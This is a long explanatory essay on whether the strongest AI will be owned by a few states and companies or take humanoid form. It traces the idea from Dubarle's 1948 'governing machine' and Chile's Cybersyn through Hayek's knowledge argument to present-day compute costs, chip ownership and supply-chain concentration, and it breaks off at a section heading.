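# Will the most powerful AI belong to a few states and companies, or take the form of humanoid robots?

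## The forecast and where it came from

One forecast is that the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) will be large central systems that governments and big companies run from data centres. Such a system, popularly called a "super-brain", would predict or steer something big, for example by steadying a stock market or warning of a disaster. People who hold this view would ask who owns the central system and who gives it orders. They tend to think that the humanoid robot, a machine of roughly human shape meant for places built for people, is the wrong thing to watch.

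Versions of the idea have circulated since 1948, and some recent ones come from people building the technology. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) that the industry is "building a brain for the world". Dario Amodei, head of its rival Anthropic, prefers the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explains this as machines with Nobel-level ability in many fields that can build things on their own, which Amodei thinks may arrive within a year or two. Fortune (2026) reports his view that such a system may pose the most serious national security threat in a century. In this picture, the system has no body but works through a computer, from which it can operate robots or laboratory equipment, and the hardware that trained it can later run millions of copies.

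Humanoid robots appear in Altman's essay as labour. Altman suggests that once people have made the first million robots, those robots could mine minerals, drive trucks and run factories, and so build more robots, chip plants and data centres.

Both men sell what they are forecasting. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, objects that technology leaders present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. That is a reason to examine each part of the forecast before believing it, which requires a few terms.

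### Training, running and owning a model

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called *weights*, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. *Training* sets the weights. A program repeatedly runs the model on enormous amounts of data or practice problems, scores the outputs, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. *Inference* is running the finished model to get an answer or an action. *Compute* is the processing power used for both, which engineers count in arithmetic operations or in chips.

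Training a model takes far more computing power than answering a query. Altman estimates that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours, roughly what an oven uses in a little over a second. The economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, cite an estimate that the computing power used to train frontier models, the most capable general models of their time, has grown four- to fivefold every year since 2010. Even at the lower rate, it grows about a thousandfold in five years.

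Weights are a file that costs almost nothing to copy, and anyone who has them and enough compute can run the model. Companies that want to keep control therefore guard the weights and sell access, so customers send their questions to a data centre and receive answers back. The developer of an *open-weight model* instead publishes the file for anyone to download and run on their own machines, and cannot later switch those copies off. "Owning AI" can thus mean holding the weights, owning the chips or having final control over what the system does, and a different party may do each.

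### Three claims in one forecast

The forecast combines three claims: that the strongest AI will run in data centres and not in humanoid bodies, that a few states and companies will hold it, and that they will use it to predict and steer large systems such as markets.

Any of these can be wrong while the others are right. If open-weight models equalled the best closed ones and compute were cheap enough, the strongest AI would still run in data centres, but thousands of organisations would have it. If the few owners mostly sold help with office work and programming, ownership would still be concentrated, but nobody would be steering an economy. Prediction does not need a single owner either, since rival traders already run predictive models against one another in the same market.

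At present, the evidence is clearest for concentrated ownership. The United States and China together control 90% of global computing power, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't*. In its 2026 development report, the World Bank warns that poorer countries may come to depend on technology they do not control, but also stresses that adapting an existing model costs far less than building one, according to Financial Express' *AI leadership remains concentrated in THESE countries, says World Bank*. Tugendhat and Ahlberg argue in *The Two Empires of AI* that a country has sovereignty only if it can design, train and operate advanced systems without anyone's permission, not merely access them. This takes elite talent, abundant energy and deep capital, and only the United States and China appear to have all three.

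Whether an AI takes the form of a robot has little bearing on who controls it, even though a robot sounds like something a household might own and a data centre like something a ministry would. *Who should be responsible for putting AGI into humanoid robots?* (Gülen, 2026), an article promotional in tone, gives examples of both corporate and shared ownership. Elon Musk has said that Tesla could be the first to put artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, into humanoids. The ASI Alliance, a blockchain group, wants to build AGI that no single company or government holds. Bank of America also describes processing moving from central cloud servers to individual devices, which would let a robot's owner run its model on the robot itself.

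| | Few owners | Many owners |
|---|---|---|
| **Data centre** | One company keeps the weights of a frontier model and sells access to it | Firms, universities and ministries each run an open-weight model on servers they own or rent |
| **Humanoid robot** | One company makes the robots and the general AI that drives them, as Musk foresees for Tesla | Households and workshops own robots that run their own models, or share AI without a single owner, as the ASI Alliance proposes |

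"Concentrated" and "humanoid" are therefore not opposites. A million robots in a million homes, all taking instructions from one company's model, would be both.

### The governing machine of 1948

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener published *Cybernetics* in October 1948. The book launched a science of control and communication in animals and machines, centred on feedback, in which a system measures the result of its action and corrects the next one. Less than ten weeks later, the Dominican friar Dominique Dubarle reviewed it in the newspaper Le Monde, under a headline about a coming "machine à gouverner", or governing machine. Triclot (2010) notes in *La machine à gouverner* that Dubarle had little evidence to draw on. The first true computer had probably run in Manchester that June, and France had none.

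Dubarle described the machine in steps, in a text that Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021) reprints in full. The machine would collect information on, say, production and markets. It would then work out how the situation would most probably develop, based on that information, the average psychology of human beings and the measures open to a government at the time. A grander version would cover every political decision of a state, or of one world government. Dubarle thought this possible in principle because anti-aircraft gunners already had devices that predicted where a plane would be, and because a machine could play chess.

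On this account, governing resembles a game as the mathematician John von Neumann defined it, in which each player picks a strategy based on what the others may do. A state with the machine becomes the shrewdest player in every game and the only coordinator of everyone's partial decisions. All other players must then choose between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with the state's plan, and the state can force this choice without violence. The account does not yet separate the claims that the machine is central, that the state has it, and that the machine's job is to steer.

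Dubarle also saw why it might not work. Human games have incomplete rules, and the rules shift as players react to each result, so predictions become unreliable. The Gallup organisation had just miscalled the American presidential election that Harry Truman won. Dubarle could think of only two conditions that would make the game stable. Either most players stay ignorant enough for skilled players to exploit, or people willingly hand their decisions to one or a few privileged leaders. This links the machine's use to its ownership, since steering would succeed only where most people could not resist or had agreed not to. Dubarle called this a hard lesson of cold mathematics but offered no theorem, so it is safer to read it as a conjecture.

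Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, quoted the review at length but argued that a governing machine was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. The real risk was that "a human being or a block of human beings" would use such machines to tighten their hold on everyone else. Leaders might even do this without machines, by adopting political techniques just as narrow and indifferent to human possibility. Wiener thought both sides in the Cold War already had something similar, a mechanistic technique used by a machine-like group of policymakers.

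Wiener's worry in this reply about the people who use the machine has aged better than his reassurance about the machine itself. He was reassured because a machine could not yet take in the enormous range of human situations, but that limit might not last. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) counts both AI systems with goals of their own and totalitarian rule by large actors who use AI among the main risks.

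### Owners before robots

In 2015 the online magazine Edge asked many scientists and writers what they thought about machines that think. Several of their answers included part of the forecast.

The astronomer Rees (2015), in *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, imagined a "hyper computer" whose forecasts would give its controller dominance in international finance and strategy. Rees thought this would differ only in degree from what "quant" hedge funds do when they trade using mathematical models. This is the most concrete version of the claim about how AI would be used, but also the weakest, because hedge funds have rivals. A better forecast earns money only until competitors copy it or trade against it, so dominance would require a lasting lead.

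In Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords*, the physicist Garrett Lisi expected the first superhuman machines to be expensive and use a lot of electricity. Lisi was fairly relaxed about companies running them, since companies mostly obey laws and have to sell people something. Lisi considered governments more dangerous because they write their own laws and compete through taxation, punishment and war, and thought they would probably build such machines first. Lisi was right about the cost but has so far been wrong about governments being first, as private firms in the United States control most of the leading systems.

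Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist, guessed the opposite about cost in *The Age Of The New Machines* (2015). He thought general AI would be relatively cheap to implement once it became feasible, so every large company, government and organisation would have to build and use it or face extinction. Its motives would at first be those of its owners. A decade later, training frontier models is expensive and inference is cheap, so Lisi was closer to right about who can build such systems and Bach about who can use them. Bach also thought that only the first owner's identity would matter if AI surpassed human ability in an instant, but he expected slower progress that would give others time to adapt.

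Two writers who did not fear the machines themselves made the sharpest statements about ownership. The computer scientist Alex Pentland (2015) wrote in *The Global Artificial Intelligence Is Here* that a worldwide system already existed, with phones, credit cards and satellites for its senses and a central brain no better than a worm's. He wanted it to grow, because he had little faith in the politicians and lawyers it might replace, but he wanted a large and varied set of people to guide it. He saw a danger in a small group steering what very large groups think and do, perhaps without their noticing. Alun Anderson (2015), a former editor of New Scientist, described climate and stock-market models in *AI Will Make Us Smart And Robots Afraid* as powerful artificial intelligences already at work. He advised readers to stop worrying about machines that think like humans and to worry about who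 will own AI.

Four years later, the computer scientist Hillis (2019), in *Emergences*, identified the humanoid image with the Golem, the artificial man of Jewish legend, a point he credited to the novelist Ian McEwan. He thought the image so compelling that people overlook the powerful artificial agents they already live among, corporations and nation states. These are hybrids of people and technology, and information technology has made them more tightly integrated. An employee could once quietly ignore a senseless or unkind policy, but when the policy is in the software, even a willing employee often cannot help.

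Hillis held that founders and shareholders influence a corporation without controlling it, and cited Ashby's law, a principle of cybernetics about how varied a controller must be. If he is right, knowing who legally owns a super-brain does not tell us who can make it act or stop. The psychologist Alison Gopnik objected in the same discussion that people's lives had on average improved after corporations and states arose, with better health and fewer accidents, and that an organisation's goals need not clash with those of individuals. Hillis answered that the issue was the balance of power, and that technology had lately done more for very large corporations than for the people trying to influence them. Both can be right, since Gopnik's evidence covers the past and Hillis was describing a recent trend.

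### The "wise king" and local knowledge

Some opponents denied that a central system could steer a society well at all. The most persistent early one was Dirk Helbing, a physicist who studies social systems. In *Google as God?* (2013), Helbing argued that all the computers in the world would never be enough to optimise an economy in real time, since supercomputers cannot even optimise the traffic lights of one big city in real time. The computation needed grows rapidly with the size of the system. A hundred lights that can each be red or green already allow 2<sup>100</sup> settings, a number with 31 digits.

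In *Will Democracy Survive Big Data and Artificial Intelligence?*, published in Scientific American after first appearing in German, Helbing and colleagues argued against rule by a "wise king" who uses everybody's data to nudge each citizen towards the right choice. They gave several reasons why the king would fail. Society's complexity grows faster than the volume of data, which grows faster than anyone's capacity to process it, so the centre ends up disregarding local facts. Nobody can settle whether the king should maximise income, sustainability, life expectancy or something else. Criminals would sooner or later take over the controls. A crowd judges well only while its members judge independently, and nudging undermines that independence.

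Their alternative was distributed control, in which many local units respond to their own surroundings. In a companion argument, *Societal, Economic, Ethical and Legal Challenges of the Digital Revolution* (2015) concedes that a central controller could imitate this, but adds that it might still overlook the variables that matter, because it would have too much data to examine and would have to choose where to look.

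The traffic-light argument counts only against finding the *best* setting, which no market or parliament finds either. Dubarle's state just had to play better than everyone else. The point about local knowledge is harder to answer. The economist Friedrich Hayek was already arguing in 1945 that central planning fails because the relevant knowledge is scattered among people on the spot and much of it cannot be passed on to planners.

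Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI changes that premise. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, say of cafés, and asks who should own the premises if everyone is to put in the most worthwhile effort. Let λ be the factor by which joint direction of both cafés multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and α the share of that value the manager could realise alone. Leaving out a term that is the same in both cases, a manager's incentive is proportional to λ/6 when headquarters owns the cafés and to 1/6 + α/2 when the managers do. Central ownership gives the stronger incentive when

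λ > 1 + 3α.

If a manager could realise half the value alone (α = 0.5), central ownership is better whenever coordination multiplies value by more than 2.5. It can also be better below that threshold, because headquarters always works harder as owner.

Hayek's case applies when the manager's knowledge of the neighbourhood can't be passed on to headquarters. Headquarters would then gain nothing by owning the ovens, and the manager would lose a fallback, so local ownership is better. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI turns more and more of this knowledge into data and model weights that headquarters can copy, as when the retailer Walmart measures local demand from its till records. In their view, this restores the incentive to centralise, and they predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less independence for local managers.

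Hayek thought some knowledge "by its nature cannot enter into statistics". Daron Acemoglu, an economist writing in Khaleej Times, took this to mean that even an all-powerful language model could not absorb it. But he worried that a few corporations might still centralise the information that most of humanity receives. Ownership of AI could therefore be concentrated even if central planning never worked.

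Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, accepts the café model as a possibility but argues that AI could also have the opposite effect. Headquarters has knowledge that is hard to pass on, such as how to manage marketing and supply chains. AI could give the café owner that knowledge, and the owner might then leave the franchise. One person with AI may do what once took a department. Generative AI has also spread fast, with 40% of American adults under 65 using it by late 2024. Goldfarb is also wary of drawing conclusions about whole economies from a model of a firm. But using an AI model doesn't mean owning it, and decentralisation requires several developers to stay in competition and regulators to leave room for open models.

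## Project Cybersyn: a state computer system for an economy

Between 1971 and 1973, Chile's government tried to steer the economy centrally with a computer system called Cybersyn. *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (Medina, 2006) reconstructs the system's history from letters, project papers and interviews with the people who built it.

Salvador Allende became president in November 1970, promising to make Chile socialist through its existing democratic institutions. By the end of 1971, the state had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 other companies. Fewer than a quarter of the firms it took in the first year were on its list of firms to take over, and workers sometimes seized factories against the president's wishes. The parties in the governing coalition divided the new management posts equally among themselves, whether or not they had competent people to fill them. National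 economic statistics took about six months to collect.

Fernando Flores, a young engineer with the third-highest post at CORFO, the state development agency, had to help manage all this. In July 1971 he wrote to Stafford Beer, a British consultant who applied cybernetics to companies, and Beer arrived that November. When Beer explained the plan to Allende, the president insisted that the system be "decentralising, worker-participative, and anti-bureaucratic". But he also told an interviewer that he would always favour a centralised economy and that companies would have to follow the government's plans, and the project never fully reconciled these two aims.

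### What the government built

The first of the four parts was Cybernet, a network of telex machines, which send typed text over a line. The team extended an existing network, which had been used to track satellites, to the nationalised firms. Beer's early reports described real-time control, but each firm could send figures only once a day, and the team struggled to get managers to do even that.

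The second part, Cyberstride, was the program that examined the figures. Engineers visited a factory, drew a flow chart of its production and picked about five quantities to track. These might include energy or raw materials used, or the share of employees absent, which the team treated as a measure of "social unease". They then set a normal range for each quantity and estimated how long the factory should need to fix a problem. Cyberstride ran on the only mainframe computer the government could spare for the project. The program discarded figures inside the normal range, flagged those outside it, and searched past figures for trends that might mean trouble later.

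A warning was supposed to go first to the factory's government-appointed manager alone. If the problem outlasted the recovery time, staff would tell the committee for that industry and then, if it was still unsolved, CORFO's general management. Senior officials would see only the problems that nobody below them had solved. Cyberstride produced its first printout in March 1972. By May 1973 the system at least partly included 26.7% of the nationalised industries, which brought in half of the sector's revenue.

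The planned economic simulator, CHECO, would have let officials test a policy on a model of the Chilean economy before adopting it. A team in England did most of the work on it. When early tests on national statistics failed, Beer and his colleagues blamed the delay in the statistics. They may have been right, but a bad model would have failed in the same way. CHECO never got past the experimental stage.

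The last part was an operations room with seven chairs in a circle and screens on the walls. It had large buttons instead of keyboards because Beer assumed that the men in the chairs could not type. The team finished a prototype in late December 1972, but it could do very little and never went into operation. On 8 September 1973, three days before the military coup in which he died, Allende asked for the room to be moved to the presidential palace. The new rulers dismantled the room after trying and failing to understand the project.

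### The strike of October 1972

The telex network was the only part of Cybersyn that the government used regularly, and it was most useful in a crisis. In October 1972 an association of 40,000 truckers stopped work to keep the government from creating a state-owned rival. Shopkeepers, bank clerks and professional associations joined them in trying to shut down the economy. Flores set up an emergency centre where Cybersyn staff and senior officials followed about 2,000 telexes a day from all over the country. Gustavo Silva, then an energy official at CORFO, said the network let the government coordinate the 200 trucks still loyal to it.

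The government survived, although Allende brought three senior officers into his cabinet as part of the settlement. Flores became economy minister. It is uncertain how much the network contributed, because the main testimony comes from insiders whom Medina interviewed some thirty years later. Even by their account, no computer predicted the strike or worked out a response. People sent messages to other people, and a central office decided where to send the trucks. Coordination of this kind needed no artificial brain, but it gives some support to Dubarle's idea that a state could win by coordinating better than its opponents.

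After the strike, CORFO used the network to compile a daily report on production, transport and shortages, which a messenger carried to the palace. Its figures were a few days old instead of six months old. But more recent figures did not enable the government to control the economy. The factory models tracked materials and finished goods, while the government's worst problems included inflation, black-market hoarding, strikes and pressure from the United States.

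### Who could see and act on the data

Beer's design gave factory managers the first chance to act, but in practice the central agency, CORFO, seems to have learned of problems before they did. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, recalled that his office received the figures every afternoon, ran them through the computer and sent the results to CORFO without notifying the managers.

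Most workers never knew that Cybersyn existed. The engineers were told to build the factory models with workers' committees, but they often talked down to the workers or dealt only with management. One engineer wrote to Beer in April 1973 that he had not met a single manager motivated by the project's central idea, and that people accepted the work only as a way to make traditional management more effective.

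By then the press had begun to attack the project. In January 1973 the Chilean magazine Ercilla ran an article about Mr Beer's "big brother", and the right-wing Qué Pasa then said in a headline that the government was controlling people by computer. In Britain, New Scientist and Science for People also published criticism that the system was too centralised. Herb Grosch, an American computing expert, doubted that anyone could have built such a model in a few months on such primitive equipment, and was glad it was only "a bad dream".

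Beer replied that factories kept almost complete control over their own operations. The centre would intervene only in serious cases, and a well-chosen recovery time would give each factory as much autonomy as the whole system could stand. He called choosing that time "designing freedom".

This is a fair description of the design but a weak guarantee of the factory's freedom, because whoever sets the recovery time decides how much freedom the factory has. With a recovery time of zero, the same program becomes a tool for constant supervision, and Benadof's account suggests that the office was already using it in roughly that way. Beer warned in 1973 that his tools could become "instruments of oppression" if a government adopted them without the rest of the plan. That year the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa invited him to build similar systems.

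### Hayek's objection

Beer had met Friedrich Hayek, the best-known critic of central planning, long before he went to Chile. *Spontaneity and Control* (Hancock, 2024) describes a 1960 symposium in Illinois where Beer presented a plan for an automatic factory to an audience that included Hayek. Beer wrote in his diary that Hayek considered the approach a revelation. Both men thought that order in a complex system arises without anyone understanding the whole. Hayek saw this as a reason to reject central planning, while Beer concluded that he should build a centre that rarely intervened.

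The scattered knowledge in Hayek's argument belongs to people in ordinary jobs. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he gives the examples of a shipper who fills half-empty steamers and of someone who knows that a machine is idle or that a colleague has an unused skill. Such knowledge goes out of date quickly, and Hayek held that economic problems arise only because things change. If nothing changed, a planner could make one plan and stick to it.

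Hayek thought that if people reported what they know as statistics, the important part would be lost. To count things, a statistician has to lump together items that differ in place or quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. Some of what a skilled person knows is also hard to put into words. Hayek added that much of this knowledge is useful only if the person who has it makes the decision or actively cooperates with whoever does.

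Prices were Hayek's alternative to reporting. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it or switch to something else. They do not need to know about the mine, and nobody has to order them to change. Each manufacturer combines one number from outside, the price, with detailed knowledge of its own business.

Cybersyn had little defence against this objection. Five numbers a day could show that a textile mill was using less cotton than usual, but not that a neighbouring mill had the right kind of cotton to spare, unless someone had thought to measure it. Beer's answer was to leave such matters to the factories, which largely concedes Hayek's point.

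### How many responses a controller needs

Beer also drew on the *law of requisite variety*, which the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby set out in 1956. Variety means the number of different states something can be in. Suppose a ministry faces 12 kinds of trouble and has 4 possible orders, and that the same order never produces the same result for two different troubles. Each order can then fix at most one kind of trouble, so the ministry can fix at most 4 of the 12. However it chooses its orders, the 12 troubles will lead to at least 12/4 = 3 different results. To get the same result every time, it needs at least 12 orders.

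Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the general form, with each variety V measured as a logarithm:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K.

E stands for the results, D for the disturbances and R for the controller's responses. K measures buffering, which is anything that absorbs disturbances without a decision, such as a full warehouse. If stocks let each order deal with two kinds of trouble, the minimum in the example falls from three results to two. A controller can therefore manage with fewer responses than there are disturbances, contrary to a common claim. A bacterium has only two actions, moving at random more often or less often, yet it copes with a complicated environment.

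The number of situations an industry can face grows quickly with the number of factories. Ten factories that can each be in three conditions have 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 possible combinations. A ministry with 1,000 standard orders for the whole industry has far too few to give each combination its own order, while ten managers with three responses each can respond in 59,049 different ways. This is a good reason to let factories deal with their own problems.

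Ashby's law does not rule out central control, though. A ministry that can send each factory its own order also has 59,049 combinations, and it can pick one with a message of only 16 binary digits, which even a telex could carry. Ashby's law concerns only whether the controller has enough combinations, whereas Helbing's traffic lights showed how hard it is to find the best one. The law counts against a centre that receives little information and gives everyone the same orders, but a centre with far more information and computing power might satisfy it.

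### Can AI record what the manager knows?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig base their reply to Hayek partly on AI's ability to record local knowledge. (Hitzig had posts at both OpenAI and Harvard when they presented the work in September 2025.) Scanning and text recognition turn paper records into data. AI can also learn experts' unspoken skills from traces of their work, such as transcripts and eye movements, and find patterns that no person could list, as in fraud detection.

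Their second argument is about how much a centre can process. Extend their café model to N cafés, of which headquarters can process only C, with λ still standing for the gain from joint direction and α for a manager's ability to go it alone. If headquarters owns them all, only C managers benefit from coordination. If the managers own them, all N keep their ordinary incentive and their fallback. Adding up the incentives, with similar cafés, central ownership does better whenever

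λ > (N/C) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 cafés and α = 0.5, coordination has to multiply value by more than 15.1 if headquarters can process ten cafés, but by only 1.51 if it can process all of them. AI raises C by reading more at once and looking up relevant facts in very large databases. The exact figures depend on the assumption that coordination multiplies value by the same factor whether it joins two cafés or a hundred, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call quite strong.

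Companies were using computers to centralise decisions long before current AI. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart connected all its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. This is good evidence that information technology can help large firms centralise, but weaker evidence about AI, since most of the rise came before current AI and may have other causes.

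The reply is strongest against Hayek's point about statistics. A modern database can record every sale in every shop with its time, place and price, so it need not lump them together. The reply is also strong against the claim that no single mind could take in so much, since a computer system isn't limited by a human's attention span. It only partly answers the objection about speed. Data that took Chile a day to collect now arrives almost at once, but a fast system can still misjudge something that has never happened before. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that people may do better in rare cases and that local decisions may be better in turbulent times, though they expect these exceptions to shrink as AI improves.

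Hayek's point about cooperation is much harder to answer. A café manager who knows that headquarters will copy a successful idea has less reason to look for one. The model includes this problem, since central ownership takes away what the manager could earn alone. In the model, coordination can outweigh that loss, but across a whole economy the loss might grow over time. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models people who learn about their own situation and, in doing so, add a little to what everyone knows. AI advice about their situation gives them less reason to learn, so they also add less to shared knowledge. The Stone Center's summary of the work, *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), warns that useful general knowledge could gradually disappear. This is a theoretical possibility, and AI that made its own discoveries might offset it, but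 recording what people know today does not ensure that they will keep learning.

People can also resist a plan or adapt to it. Better data would not have made Chile's striking truckers drive. Others may change their behaviour once they know how a planner reacts, which economists call the Lucas critique. A planner also cannot directly observe what people want. Hayek wrote that only individuals know the relative importance of their own ends, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that machines may always struggle to learn preferences perfectly.

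The largest gap is between planning a firm and planning an economy. Walmart can plan centrally because it trades in markets, where it can use prices to judge what tin, fuel and labour are worth elsewhere. A system that ran the whole economy would have to work out those values itself, and the café model does not show how. Coordination can also improve without a central owner. Goldfarb points to Shopify, which gives small sellers tools for payments, logistics and analysis but leaves business decisions to them. AI may therefore allow much larger centrally run organisations than Hayek expected, without allowing any one of them to replace the market.

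## Frontier models: who can build them and how quickly others catch up

Chile's government could spare only one mainframe computer for Cybersyn, whereas a company training a frontier model today uses hundreds of thousands of specialised chips at once, which few organisations can afford. Yet within months of a leading model's release, another developer often releases one about as good that anyone can download. How much power a few owners could gain from their models depends on how much it costs to be first and how long the lead lasts.

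### The price of a training run

Suppose a training run takes 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations and each chip delivers 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. That is about 40% of the rated speed of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, in 16-bit arithmetic. Chips lose the rest of the time waiting for data and for one another. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip completes about 3.46 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, so the run occupies

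10<sup>27</sup> ÷ (3.46 × 10<sup>21</sup>) ≈ 290,000 chips.

OpenAI's spending on cloud computing gives a rough price for the 100-day run. The company reportedly spent $16 billion in 2025, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), also by Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew over the same year from the equivalent of about 386,000 H100s to 1.74 million. If OpenAI had the equivalent of a million H100s on average, each cost about $16,000 a year, and the 100-day run would cost about $1.3 billion.

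A newer deal implies a higher price. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2. If the whole payment were for Colossus 1, the run would cost about $4 billion. That estimate is probably too high, because the payment also covers part of Colossus 2 and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium.

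The final run is only part of the expense. Researchers first test ideas in smaller experiments, and Epoch AI estimated that these took most of the compute OpenAI used for research and training in 2024. If that pattern still holds, developing the model takes more than twice the compute of the final run and costs at least $2.6 billion, excluding salaries.

Few organisations have the chips to build frontier models. According to Epoch AI's middle estimates, Google DeepMind had the use of 1.58 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab about a million, and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI 615,000. Some of these estimates are rough, and Google DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million. The example run would take up a sixth of OpenAI's capacity, or nearly half of SpaceXAI's, for over three months. A newcomer with enough money might still have to wait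 for chips. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) notes that such costs favour firms that can finance projects internally or reserve scarce capacity years ahead.

### Why high fixed costs favour few suppliers

Since weights cost almost nothing to copy, a company pays for training once, however many people use the result. Let F be the fixed cost of developing the model, q the number of users, and c the cost of serving one user for a year. Then

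average cost = F/q + c.

OpenAI serves around a billion people, and about half of its compute in 2025 went to inference, which comes to roughly $8 a person. The table assumes F is $3 billion, a little above the minimum just worked out, and divides a billion users equally among different numbers of suppliers.

| Suppliers | Users each | Fixed cost per user | Average cost per user |
|---|---|---|---|
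| 1 | 1 billion | $3 | $11 |
| 2 | 500 million | $6 | $14 |
| 5 | 200 million | $15 | $23 |
| 10 | 100 million | $30 | $38 |
| 100 | 10 million | $300 | $308 |

A hundred small suppliers would each have to charge about $308 a year to break even, and a single large one could undercut them all at $11. But a second supplier adds only $3 to the average cost, which many customers would pay to have a choice. On these numbers, the market has room for a handful of firms. It has room for fewer if F grows faster than the number of users. If F were $12 billion, five suppliers would each have an average cost of $68, against $20 for a single supplier.

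Marciniak adds two reasons the same firms may stay ahead. More compute makes a better model, which attracts customers, whose payments buy more compute. And a customer who has adapted data, security procedures and staff training to one provider finds it expensive to leave.

This assumes every supplier has to pay F. Someone who downloads an open-weight model pays only c, so cheap copying protects a big developer only as long as the weights stay secret.

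### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. *AI Chip Owners*, whose dataset provides these shares, estimates how many chips each maker delivered from its revenue, then divides them among buyers using company statements, analysts' estimates and press reports. It converts different chips to a common unit by comparing how many 8-bit operations each can do at its peak. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so each one counts as about 2.3 H100s.

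Since all five companies are American, American firms must own at least 71% of the total. An earlier survey, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, 2025), catalogued roughly 500 machines and found about 75% of their combined performance in the United States and 15% in China. Companies' share grew from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while that of governments and universities fell. These figures are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's, because the survey recorded where machines stood and covered only 10–20% of world capacity, while Epoch AI records who bought the chips and leaves out those smuggled into China. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* attributes nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models to the United States and China.

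The companies that own the chips often don't have the best models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute. Anthropic rents from Google and SpaceX, among others, and both develop competing models. A chip owner could in principle cut off a developer that rents from it, but it would then have idle chips and no copy of the developer's weights.

The five leading labs named above also don't use most of the world's AI compute yet. At the end of 2025 they used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, out of roughly 16 million in operation. Much of the rest served smaller developers or ran the systems that choose which posts and ads people see online. All the chips in operation could have done more than fifty runs like the example at once. The leading labs may come to use most of the world's compute, because OpenAI has been quadrupling its compute every year while the world total triples.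 Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the world's compute and kept up that pace, they would have 40% in two and a half years and about 80% within five.

### Concentration further up the supply chain

Labs depend on cloud companies, which depend on chip makers, which depend on a few suppliers of tools and materials. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures each of these layers with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities use to judge mergers. The formula is

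HHI = 10,000 × (s<sub>1</sub>² + s<sub>2</sub>² + s<sub>3</sub>² + …),

where each s is one participant's share of the market. Four equal firms give 10,000 × 4 × 0.25² = 2,500, and a monopoly gives 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same value. American agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Where a source lumps small participants together, Akimitsu leaves out their squared shares, so the true index can only be higher. The values are for July 2026.

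| Layer | Leading share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (top provider) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins logic and memory into one chip | 90% (TSMC, Taiwan) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
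| Extreme-ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits | 100% (ASML, Netherlands) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Gallium, a metal used in chips | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |

Concentration rises from the models, which get most of the public attention, to the inputs, which get little. But part of the rise comes from a change of unit, because Akimitsu counts firms in the upper rows and countries for minerals. Counted by country, the developers of frontier models score about 5,539 in 2026, almost the same as cobalt mining at 5,562. Their score was 2,977 in 2023, though the 2026 value is provisional because it covers only 23 models. The change of unit doesn't explain the rise from cloud companies to ASML, since both are counted by firm.

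The low figure for models is also somewhat doubtful because it comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers send requests to many models. It does not include people who use the ChatGPT app on their phones.

An input can be essential to a product even if it makes up little of the cost. If gallium accounted for a thousandth of the cost of a chip, doubling its price would raise that cost by about a thousandth, but losing the supply altogether would stop production. China began to require export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned its export to the United States in 2024. ASML, TSMC and the Chinese government can use their control of inputs to make it very hard for others to build AI, but that doesn't let them control models that already exist.

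### How a lead might grow

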